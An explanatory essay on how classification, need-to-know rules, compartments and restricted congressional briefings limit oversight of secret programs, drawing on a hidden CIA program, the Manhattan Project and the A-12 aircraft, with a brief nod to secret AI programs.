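# How Secrecy Narrows Control: Classification, Compartments and Restricted Briefings, from the Manhattan Project to Frontier AI

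## How secrecy rules limit who can steer a program

To keep information from foreign adversaries and others who could misuse it, U.S. government officials mark it as secret, vet the people who may handle it, and admit only some of those people to any particular program. These secrecy rules also limit who inside the government can question, correct or shut down a program, because nobody can do any of those things without knowing the program exists.

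Leon Panetta became director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in early 2009. Four months later, on June 23, he learned that the agency had a secret counterterrorism program and ended it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cheney linked to secrecy of CIA program*. Unnamed officials told the press that Vice President Dick Cheney had directed the CIA eight years earlier not to inform Congress, the Lawrence Journal-World reported in *Sources* (2009). The directors between then and Panetta's arrival also kept the program from Congress, on the ground that it was not developed enough to merit a briefing. Panetta disagreed and briefed both intelligence committees on June 24. Seven Democrats on the House committee then wrote a letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Intelligence Democrats Panetta Testified That CIA Misled Congress* (2009), saying that Panetta had testified that top CIA officials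 "concealed significant actions from all members of Congress".

### Who may see a secret

*Classification* means marking government information so that only authorized people may see it. The president sets the rules, except those for nuclear weapons data, which has its own statute. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order still defined the system in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) described it in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO is the National Archives office that supervises classification.

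A person may see information at these levels only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. The finding of eligibility is usually called a *clearance*, an official judgment that someone may be trusted with information up to a given level. *Need-to-know* is the rule that a cleared person may see a secret only if their own task requires it. A naval engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore cannot read the file of a CIA agent in Moscow just because the file is also Top Secret. An older executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, also requires government employees to have both a clearance and a need-to-know.

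Access to secret information depends heavily on who applies the need-to-know test. Obama's order defines need-to-know as "a determination within the executive branch" that a person requires the information for a lawful and authorized government function. In practice, whoever already holds the information often makes this determination, and must check a colleague's identity, clearance and reason for asking. The person's assigned work also matters, so someone who suspects that a program is illegal or badly designed, but whose job does not include reviewing it, has no obvious way to pass the test.

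Two further practices tighten access. *Compartmentalization* divides a program so that each participant sees only part of it. *Reading in* a person means formally admitting them to a particular secret program, usually by adding their name to a list and having them sign an agreement. Reading in is routine for a *special access program*, a classified program with stricter access limits than its classification level alone would require.

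The order also limits secrecy. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, and they must leave information unclassified if they significantly doubt the need to classify it. Enforcement is weaker, and the rule on doubtful cases creates no right enforceable in court. Agencies must give people who challenge a classification an impartial review and protect them from retribution, but only an "authorized holder", someone who already meets all three conditions for access, may bring a challenge. Outsiders can instead request a declassification review and, as ISOO describes, appeal to an interagency panel, but they must at least suspect that there is something to request.

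### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the legal right to change or stop a program. *Effective control* means having the knowledge and practical means to do so, whatever one's title. Panetta had formal authority over the counterterrorism program from the day he took office, but he had effective control only from June 23, and he used it at once. Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945 knowing almost nothing about the atomic bomb, was in much the same position with a larger program. Conversely, a scientist or legislator may know a program in detail but have no means of changing it.

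For any secret program it therefore helps to make three separate counts:

- the people who knew that the program existed;
- the people who understood it as a whole;
- the people who could change or stop it.

The people who knew the CIA program existed included earlier directors, some CIA staff and, according to the officials, Cheney. Panetta did not know for his first four months as director, and Congress did not know for eight years. The press accounts do not make clear who understood the whole effort. Once Panetta knew, he could stop the program without anyone's permission. The committees could do nothing until he told them, and by then he had already ended it.

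The people who understand a secret program and the people who can control it are overlapping but different groups. A president can cancel a program after a ten-minute briefing that leaves most of it unexplained, while a specialist who understands all of it may have to obey orders. The only knowledge that effective control always requires is that the program exists. Congress might conceivably end a hidden program by cutting a budget line whose purpose it did not know, but only by accident. Timing also matters, because an official who learns of an operation after it has finished can investigate or punish but not prevent it.

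### From secrecy to lost control

Secrecy narrows control in four steps, and a program need not go through all of them for the effect to be large.

In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) points out that ordinary secrecy inhibits outside criticism, while ignorance of a secret's existence makes it impossible. The program's managers also lose out, because an expert who could have warned them about a flaw has no reason to come forward, and they never learn that the warning was available.

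Insiders who see only one part of a program cannot judge the whole. On the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, most workers learned only what their jobs required. *Security and Secrecy* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) describes General Leslie Groves as the only person who knew the entire project. A worker who knows only their own job can report a faulty valve but, however sharp or conscientious they are, lacks the facts to question whether the plant should exist.

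Even people fully admitted to a secret often cannot consult experts or appeal to anyone else. When the White House briefed only the "Gang of Eight", a group of senior congressional leaders, on a surveillance program after 2001, critics objected that the members could not discuss a complex program with the legal and technical experts on their own staffs, according to *Informing Congress of Intelligence Activities* (2009), a memo by Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz for Harvard's Belfer Center. Officials in the executive branch can face the same problem. Pozen argues that an official who objects to a widely known kind of secret can raise the objection with many colleagues without exposing anything, whereas one who objects to a closely held secret may have no recourse short of telling the press. If he is right, extreme secrecy can make a dramatic leak more likely.

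Finally, whoever decides who may know about a secret program also decides who can criticize it. Cheney's chief of staff, David Addington, personally decided who in President George W. Bush's inner circle could know about that same surveillance program, according to an inspectors general's report described by the television station 6abc. These choices matter because different kinds of people ask different questions. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. If several Justice Department lawyers, whose first duty is to enforce the law, also knew, they would probably object that domestic and international law forbid assassination. If they could not stop the plot themselves, they might raise the objection with other officials. Telling a few more people could therefore change the outcome, which gives the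 plot's managers a reason to exclude them.

Agency heads can restrict even the oversight of ISOO, the office that monitors the classification system. Obama's order gives ISOO's director access to special access programs, but an agency head may limit that access to the director and one employee, or to the director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive. A director without staff can confirm that a program exists and follows the rules on paper, but would find it much harder to examine how the program works.

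### Secrets whose existence is itself secret

The first of these steps depends on whether outsiders know that there is a secret. Pozen builds his theory on this distinction, which he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. Suppose an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance last week, but not what anyone said. The conversation is a *shallow secret*, and she can ask about it, guess at it or complain. It would be a *deep secret* if she had no idea that the meeting took place, and being vigilant would not help her.

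Secrecy within a government is harder to classify than secrecy between a boss and an employee, because one office may know all about a program while another has never heard of it. Pozen therefore treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways: how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. A government secret is deep when a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does. It is shallow when ordinary citizens know that something is being kept from them and can roughly estimate what it is. A program that the executive branch discloses to Congress or the courts but hides from the public falls in between. By these measures, a waived special access program, which the Defense Department describes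 only to the heads of the defense committees, is deeper than one it reports to Congress in the normal way.

Whether a secret is deep or shallow depends on how broadly it is described. During the Second World War everyone expected the government to be developing new weapons, so the atomic bomb was a shallow secret when described simply as a new weapon. It was a deep secret when described as a nuclear weapon, because hardly anyone outside the field could have expected one. Pozen offers no general rule for choosing the level of description. His practical test is notice, meaning whether what people already knew gave them a fair chance of anticipating what was hidden. The level matters for control because approving "weapons research" does not mean that a citizen or legislator has judged any specific weapon.

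### Secrecy as regulation

Thirteen years before Pozen, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy reached a related conclusion about the system as a whole. Congress had created it by statute, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired it. "Secrecy is a form of government regulation," the Moynihan Commission (1997) wrote in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, but unlike with other regulation, the public cannot know its extent or content. People affected by a secrecy decision may never learn that it was made, so they may be unable to lobby against it as a factory owner can lobby against a safety rule. When Moynihan presented the Commission's work to Congress that May, he drew on the German sociologist Max Weber's account of organizations. Weber had observed that bureaucracies guard official secrets with unusual zeal, and on this view secrecy serves an agency's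 standing against its rivals as well as the nation's safety.

The commission found that the system did very little to limit new secrets. About two million federal officials and another million people in industry could classify information, and they did so an estimated 3.6 million times in 1995. Excessive secrecy left policymakers less than fully informed. Officials also routinely leaked secrets to win policy disputes, which gave the least scrupulous the advantage.

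The commission's main proposal was a law that would have allowed classification only where officials could demonstrate a need, required them to weigh the public benefit of disclosure, and specified that it gave no authority to withhold information from Congress. The commission did not expect overnight change, but thought a statute would give officials grounds to refuse to classify information and supervisors grounds to ask why they had classified it. Congress did not adopt the proposal. Nearly two decades later, Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a private group that seeks the release of government records, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out (*National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious Classification System*, 2016). One exception was the National Declassification Center,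 which Obama established by executive order. The center helps release old records, but it does not help officials who need to know about a program while it is running.

### The case for keeping secrets

None of these critics wants to abolish secrecy, and there are good reasons for it. The most familiar is that it keeps military plans and weaknesses in a country's defenses from enemies who could use them to attack. Secrecy also protects sources. The Moynihan Commission wanted "zero tolerance" for the release of information that would expose an informant to death or cripple the interception of foreign communications. Secrecy allows frank advice too, since officials who expect their words to be published may avoid raising unpopular options or admitting that they have changed their minds. Pozen adds that it protects private information the government holds about individuals, and that a blanket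 rule of secrecy can cost less to run than case-by-case decisions about release.

These reasons justify hiding the contents of a secret far more often than hiding its existence. The public knows that Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private conference, and that knowledge does not seem to harm their discussions. Similarly, people who want the government to keep their records confidential also want to know that it holds them and under what rules.

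Denying information to enemies is the harder case, because sometimes a hint is enough to ruin the plan. If a foreign government hears that the CIA is considering an unnamed action against an unnamed leader, its intelligence service will start investigating. Adversaries can also piece together small disclosures that are each harmless alone. Pozen accepts all this and adds a domestic example in which health officials temporarily withhold news of a new virus, whose danger they cannot yet judge, to avoid needless panic. But he objects that such reasoning assumes the secret-keepers are the right people to decide which outcome is better. How much resistance the CIA should face to an assassination plot is partly a question of values, and full secrecy leaves that question to the people who proposed the plot.

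Evidence on whether hidden programs turn out worse is hard to find. As Pozen acknowledges, a researcher would need to measure both the depth of a secret and the quality of the resulting policy, and could study only secrets that eventually came out. The historical record therefore overrepresents programs that leaked, failed or grew too large to hide, and it may omit undisclosed successes and abuses alike.

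## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945

In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt approved the transfer of most of the government's atomic research to the War Department, and in September the Army put the Manhattan Project under Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the form of uranium that a bomb needs, reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapon. By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and at its peak the project employed about 130,000 people. Many of them found out what they had been working on when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945.

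### How the compartments worked

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a U.S. government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes his rule that each person should know everything the job required "and nothing else". The civilian agencies that ran the research before him had divided up information mainly in laboratories, and the Army extended the practice to almost every part of the project. Its regulations put employees into small teams and forbade each team to inspect or discuss the work of the others. Officials split up the blueprints of each production plant so that no one person could see what the whole plant did. They required suppliers to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several firms.

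The color of a worker's badge showed how much they were allowed to know. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, construction workers and junior engineers generally had low-level clearances and wore red or blue badges, while senior scientists wore white ones and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Most workers did not know exactly what their own building produced. At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, officials gave employees a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product. A worker there who wanted to raise a concern would have had to rely on that explanation.

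Groves kept the sites separate as well as the teams, and nobody could travel between them without his permission. In June 1943 he agreed on rules for exchanges between Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists were developing the reactors. Staff could share only information that would benefit the work at both places, and the agreement named the people who could share it. It ruled out any exchange about production reactors, weapons or the schedule. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a group leader chosen for the purpose visited Chicago. Anyone who needed an exception had to apply to Groves or to his deputy, the district engineer.

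Groves also controlled the people who enforced these rules. Major John Lansdale ran a counterintelligence group inside the Army's intelligence office at the Pentagon but reported directly to Groves. Lansdale asked each of the Army's regional commands to name an officer who would report to him, bypassing that officer's own commander. When the War Department decided to break up its domestic counterintelligence work at the start of 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's group into his own organization. The project eventually had eleven branch security offices and agents who posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers.

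Groves took over the research in the autumn and winter of 1942 by letting the civilian agency's contracts expire and replacing them with Army ones. In his memoir, excerpted by the blog Isegoria in *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025), he wrote that some of the people involved later did not seem to know when the change had happened.

### The committee above Groves

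Formally, Groves had several layers of supervision. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, appointed him, and he answered to Stimson and to General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. According to the *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*, both men also sat on a policy group that Roosevelt had chosen. The other members were Vice President Henry Wallace and two scientists who ran wartime research for the government, Vannevar Bush and James Conant.

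These people had too little time to follow the work, so in September 1942 they set up a Military Policy Committee to do it. Stimson suggested seven or nine members. Groves objected because he thought he could keep three people well informed, according to *Military Policy Committee* on Kris Yotam's wiki. He prevailed, and the members were Bush (with Conant as his alternate), Rear Admiral William Purnell for the Navy and General Wilhelm Styer for the Army. Groves's position was sensible, since a large board would have been slower and more likely to leak. But the arrangement also meant that the committee learned about the project largely from Groves, whom it was supervising.

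At first the committee made real decisions. In December 1942 Bush, Conant, Purnell, Styer and Groves agreed to proceed with the Chicago reactor method and to build an electromagnetic plant of 500 tanks, according to minutes signed by Groves (1942). In spring 1943 the same five discussed where to use the first bomb. Groves noted a general preference for attacking a Japanese fleet in Truk harbor, where deep water would hinder salvage if the bomb failed to explode.

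The committee's role then shrank. Groves described the change in 1960s interviews with the writer Stephane Groueff, published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history collection. He said the early minutes listed decisions reached at the meeting. Later minutes had a second item for decisions that Groves had already made and was reporting. That item grew until the last few sets of minutes contained almost no decisions by the committee.

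Groves's superiors asked for even less. Groves recalled giving Marshall a first report in December 1942, nothing for the next eight months, and about three more written reports before the end of the war. He wrote the second, in August 1943, only because he had suddenly heard that Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, were about to meet in Quebec and would discuss the bomb. Marshall thought the report had arrived too late and had an aide put it in a safe. During that period Groves's engineers could not make a usable barrier, the porous material that one of the Oak Ridge plants depended on, and Groves saw no reason to tell Marshall. Groves told Groueff that in Marshall's place he would have demanded reports, and that nobody in that position should have let him go "freewheeling".

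Groves was looking back after twenty years, and he had some interest in showing how much he had done alone. Secrecy was not the only cause, because Marshall habitually left his subordinates to get on with their work. But on an ordinary Army program of this size, auditors, rival departments and congressional staff would have asked questions even if the chief of staff did not, whereas most of them knew too little about this one to know what to ask.

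Roosevelt learned about the project mainly from Bush, who saw him occasionally. By his own account, Groves met the president about it only once and did not know whether Roosevelt ever asked about its progress. The president also kept secrets from his advisers. In September 1944 he negotiated postwar atomic energy policy with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the question. Bush complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through". The State Department was no better placed to advise him. Groves recalled in *Groves interview Fred Freed* (1963) that Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, said afterwards that Roosevelt had apparently feared a leak from someone in the department.

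### What Congress knew

At first the Army paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. Some came from the general budget of the Army's Corps of Engineers and some from a line called "Expediting Production", which Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, supervised. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, described the constant problem of getting money from Congress while keeping the secret. In closed sessions he and Marshall had mentioned the project to a House subcommittee only "in a general way".

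Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that investigated waste in war production. In 1943 it decided to inspect the works at Pasco, Washington, part of Hanford. The War Department refused, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts. When a Washington Post columnist reported late that year that the committee would soon investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State, the Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

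By early 1944 the project had outgrown these arrangements. Its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties. On February 18, Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin, in Rayburn's office. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the likely power of the weapon, and Marshall described how it might help win the war. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, bringing the number of members of Congress briefed to seven. The senators were the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges of the subcommittee that handled military spending.

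All seven agreed to help. Congress then approved $800 million under "Expediting Production," according to the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She searched the records of the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody asking what the line was for. The seven had the power to refuse the money but little basis for deciding whether they should, because everything they knew about the project's prospects came from the officials who wanted the funding. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard of fission before the meeting. Another senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going.

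Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was not among the seven. He visited military sites at his own expense to look for waste, and he grew suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. On February 24, 1945, Patterson and Groves met Engel and two colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that the people behind the project were about the best in science and industry, and that he himself did not know its nature. Engel replied that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson suggested to Stimson that they show Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

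Representative Engel threatened to denounce the waste in a speech. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves recalled spending an afternoon with Stimson drafting a reply. Stimson and Taber talked Engel out of objecting on the House floor by promising him a visit. In May 1945, Engel, Taber and three other members of the Appropriations Committee (Clarence Cannon, George Mahon and Buell Snyder) spent two days at Oak Ridge, guided by Groves and the district engineer. They came back ready to support the project's budget. Groves later wrote that they had been impressed enough to ask whether he needed more money, but Edmondson treats this story with caution. Senators got a similar tour, of Hanford, only after Japan had surrendered.

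Engel got further than Truman because he was willing to raise the matter in public. He knew less about the bomb than any of the seven leaders, but the War Department could not risk a speech about a mysterious factory in Tennessee. Even so, he got only a guided tour, three months before Hiroshima, when the Army had already spent most of the money. Congress did not have a committee with a legal right to know about atomic programs until 1946.

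### When Truman learned of the bomb

Groves insisted that nobody should have access to the secret "solely by virtue of his commission or official position". Even being vice president did not guarantee access. Wallace had taken part in atomic policy since at least December 1941, when he attended a meeting of the top policy group described in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account of the project. When Truman replaced Wallace as vice president in January 1945, Roosevelt told Truman nothing about the project.

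Roosevelt died on April 12. That evening, after Truman was sworn in, Stimson told him briefly about a new explosive of almost unbelievable power. On April 25, Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing on the program. In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, dated April 23, Groves (1945) estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. For almost two weeks, Truman had formal authority as commander in chief over a weapon he knew little about beyond its existence. As a senator, he had tried to investigate the same program two years earlier.

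Truman had more than three months after the briefing in which he could have stopped the program, but he had inherited a nearly finished weapon and advisers who expected to use it. Groves later compared him to "a little boy on a toboggan" who never had a chance to say yes and could only have said no. In *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 article based on the project's newly opened files, Knebel and Bailey reported that they found no record in those files of an affirmative decision by Truman to drop the bomb. Groves's comparison makes Truman sound more helpless than he was, but it does illustrate how much harder it is to change a program after others have spent three years and $2 billion on it.

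### How scientists' objections traveled

A scientist's chance of being heard depended on whom he could reach. Bush and Conant could see Secretary of War Stimson when they wanted to. On September 30, 1944, they wrote to him urging that the United States demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan, and the letter didn't have to pass through anyone who could hold it back. The Chicago physicists who came to similar views the next year had no such access.

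One of them was Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start atomic research. According to Groves, who disliked him, by 1942 Szilard wanted to replace Bush and Conant with a committee of scientists that included himself. He never got one. In May 1945 Stimson formed an Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its Scientific Panel gave the laboratories a voice, but only through four men who were running them: Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Officials created the panel partly to appease discontented scientists, in the view of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

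In June 1945 a group in Chicago chaired by the physicist James Franck finished a report arguing against using the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. Franck took it to Washington on June 12, hoping to give it to Secretary of War Stimson, but could only leave it with Stimson's office. The Scientific Panel was given the question of whether a demonstration could replace an attack, and on June 16 it reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Franck's group had no opportunity to argue its case before Stimson or the president.

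Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman, and by July 17 he had 70 signatures. To respect the security rules, he sent it through official channels, starting with Compton, who headed the Chicago work. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, on July 24, and Nichols sent it to Groves the next day. Nichols recommended that Groves forward this and other papers from the scientists to the president "with proper comments". Groves kept the petition until August 1, when he had it delivered to Stimson's office, where it stayed. The Army had issued the order for the attack on July 25, and Truman never saw the petition.

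Knebel and Bailey found that two objections apparently got through. One was a letter from O. C. Brewster, an engineer who worked on atomic production. The other came from Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, who sat on the Interim Committee and wanted to warn Japan first. Truman did not get the chance to read the petition, though he might well have rejected it too, since his advisers were desperate to avoid the casualties of an invasion. The signatories could not take their case elsewhere, because writing to a newspaper or a senator, as they could have done in an ordinary policy dispute, would have broken the law.

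### Did compartments help the work?

Besides defending compartmentalization on security grounds, Groves believed that it "greatly improved overall efficiency" by making people stick to their own tasks instead of satisfying their curiosity. His view had some logic. Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many parts of a vast undertaking, most of which was construction and manufacturing. Secrecy also freed him from the usual politics of where to build and whom to hire. The project went from laboratory research to a working bomb in about two and a half years.

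Many scientists thought the project would have gone faster with less compartmentalization. Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said researchers had failed to realize they could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb because the relevant facts were in different compartments. Szilard was a bitter opponent of Groves and nobody can test his figure, but milder critics reported similar problems. In December 1942 Compton proposed freeing more senior people from the restrictions, and six months later Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because he felt the policy made a hard job nearly impossible. Franck conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be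 unrelenting about secrecy, though at a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

Los Alamos is the closest thing to a test of Groves's rule, because Oppenheimer insisted that his scientists needed to talk to one another to solve the hardest problems. He held weekly colloquia where anyone with a white badge could hear about the whole laboratory's progress and main difficulties. Groves tolerated this inside the fence, while censors read the mail and guards controlled the gates. By the summer of 1945, the laboratory had produced two working bomb designs. This suggests that Groves's rule was a poor fit for research, where people often cannot say in advance which facts they will need. It does not prove that openness would have helped at Oak Ridge, where most people were operating machinery.

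At Oak Ridge, secrecy created a safety hazard, which Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers moving large containers of uranium solution. The staff knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction can start in a solution with far less uranium than a bomb needs. The radiation could have killed people nearby. The Army had kept the physics from the plant for secrecy, so the staff could not have spotted the danger by being more careful. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how the process worked. The officers in charge relented, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

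Feynman told the story for laughs decades later and may have embellished some details. It still shows a flaw in the need-to-know rule. Officials had to decide what the plant's staff needed to know before understanding all the ways the plant could fail. Segrè caught the mistake only because someone let him cross from one compartment to another.

### What the secrecy kept out

Groves said in 1963 that the main purpose of the secrecy was complete military surprise, and it succeeded, since Japan had no warning of an atomic attack. In early 1944 the Military Policy Committee reported that it had found no Axis espionage against the project, and the National Counterintelligence Center's history reports no evidence of any during the rest of the war. Security staff still opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project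 Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), and in most cases found carelessness or ignorance.

Soviet spying was much more successful. By February 1943 American agents knew that Soviet officials were getting information from the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California. That was a year before Stimson told the Speaker of the House that the project existed. By April 1944 a Soviet agent in Chicago had obtained considerable technical information from employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory. The most useful material came from Los Alamos, where David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, passed secrets to Moscow. The project's security officers did not learn of the spying there until after the war.

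Need-to-know gave people access according to their jobs, and the project's spies had jobs that qualified. A physicist like Fuchs would have needed to know a great deal about the bomb under any rules that let him work on it. Oppenheimer's colloquia may have made spying easier at Los Alamos, the site with the freest discussion, but spies had also reached Berkeley and Chicago. The rule excluded Truman's committee and Engel because their jobs didn't qualify, even though neither posed any threat to the country.

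Groves was willing to take security risks when he thought the bomb required it. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer, despite a counterintelligence officer's warning about Oppenheimer's Communist associations, because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". He never made a comparable exception for a critic or an investigator, because his job was to build a bomb quickly and did not include making sure that others could question it.

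### Who knew, who understood and who could stop it

Many people knew that a secret project existed, including its 130,000 workers, their neighbors and, by 1945, the many members of Congress who had heard rumors. Far fewer knew that its purpose was to build an atomic bomb: the senior scientists, some officials and officers, their British counterparts, the seven congressional leaders and the Soviet government.

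Very few people understood the project as a whole. Groves came closest, but he left Oak Ridge almost entirely to Nichols and described himself as "familiar with" the barrier without knowing it in detail. Bush and Conant understood the science and the policy well but were less involved in daily operations. Roosevelt had at most a general picture, and Truman had none until April 1945.

The president could have stopped the program at any time, and Stimson and Marshall could at least have removed Groves or changed his orders. The seven congressional leaders could have cut off its money after 1944, if they had been willing to refuse a wartime request from the president. The scientists could resign, as Condon did, but they had no way to force the president to hear them. In practice Groves made most of the decisions, and the few people with the authority to overrule him relied on him for much of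 what they knew about the program.

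## Special access programs and the A-12 attack aircraft

On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers, would fly early the next year. He mentioned no obstacle to finishing its development under the existing contract. In January 1991 the Navy canceled the A-12, which was at least $1 billion over budget and had never flown. Analysts in the Navy and the Pentagon had been warning of an overrun since 1989. The A-12 was a special access program, but Congress had much stronger rights to learn about it than it had with the atomic bomb.

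### How a special access program begins

The U.S. Code's *Title 50*, in its rules for civilian agencies, defines a special access program as one set up by an agency head whom the president has authorized to classify information as Secret or Top Secret. According to *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), a Congressional Research Service briefing, the Defense Department officials who could approve one in the A-12's time were the Secretary of Defense, the heads of the military services and a deputy under secretary for security policy. The proposer had to explain why normal security was not enough. A program was allowed only if ordinary procedures could not limit need-to-know tightly enough and only a small number of people would need access. It ended automatically after five years unless officials renewed it.

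Officials may order an extra background investigation before reading someone into a program. As on the Manhattan Project, nobody qualifies by rank or title alone. The Pentagon read in one A-12 analyst the same day a senior official asked, but without such a request an analyst could wait for years.

The Defense Department admits that an *acknowledged* program exists but keeps its details secret, as it did with the B-2 bomber in 1989. The existence of an *unacknowledged* program is itself classified, as the F-117 stealth fighter's was until November 1988. A *waived* program is one that the Secretary of Defense has also exempted from normal reporting to Congress.

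### What Congress must learn

In the 1980s Congress grew worried about how much it was spending on programs that few members could examine. The House Armed Services Committee calculated that funding for these programs, loosely called "black" programs, had risen eightfold between 1981 and 1986. It also reported that Pentagon investigators had found that a quarter of contractors' special access operations had never had a security inspection. Congress responded in December 1987 by enacting what is now section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code.

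By March 1 each year, the Secretary of Defense must send the defense committees a report giving the total budget request for special access programs. For each program, the report must briefly describe the work and its main milestones, list the cost in each past year, and estimate the total cost and the cost over the next several years. A second report, due by February 1, must justify the special status of each new program and identify any existing program with similar technology or a similar mission, so a committee can spot duplication that people inside one compartment could not see. A note printed with the statute lists both reports among requirements that ended on December 31, 2021, but does not list the statute's other rules.

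One of those rules, in force since October 1991, bars the department from starting a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the committees. A chairman who objects can use that time to question officials and threaten the program's funding, but the statute gives no one in Congress a veto.

The Secretary may also waive, case by case, the requirement to include particular information in a report, after determining that including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give the omitted information and the reasons for the waiver to the chairman and ranking minority member of each defense committee.

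The statute counts six panels as defense committees, namely each chamber's Armed Services Committee, Appropriations Committee and Appropriations subcommittee on defense. Two leaders from each panel make at most 12 members of Congress, or fewer if someone leads both a full Appropriations Committee and its defense subcommittee. That is four more than the eight who may hear about the most sensitive covert actions. The limit here was also eight until 1990, when Congress expanded the definition from four panels to six. The waiver clause does not mention the 30-day rule, so on its face the statute still requires notice to the full committees before a waived program starts. It does not specify how much that notice must reveal.

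These 12 people have considerable formal power because their committees write the defense budget, but they have less freedom to consult colleagues and staff. Under the practice Maroni described, a member who knew about a program could not decide that a colleague needed to know about it. A committee's leaders could recommend someone for access, but the Defense Department made the decision. Members' personal staff generally could not get clearances for these programs.

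Civilian agencies have less room to restrict what they tell Congress. If they waive a reporting requirement, Title 50 of the U.S. Code still requires them to give the information to the full oversight committees and the congressional leadership. A newer section of Title 50, enacted in March 2022, covers any part of the government that the other rules miss, including programs set up at the president's direction. A secret AI program run from a White House office, for example, would probably fall under it. The head of such an office must report each year to the majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and must wait 30 days after notifying them before starting a program. The newer section has no waiver. It requires the office to inform only these four members, but the office may not spend any money on the program until its head has briefed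 them. Section 119 contains no such ban on spending.

### Where the warnings about the A-12 stopped

In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, with a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The government and the companies would share costs between those two figures, and the companies would pay everything above the ceiling. The companies were supposed to fly the aircraft by June 1990. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives these terms and summarizes the Navy's own inquiry, which its deputy general counsel, Chester Paul Beach, completed in November 1990.

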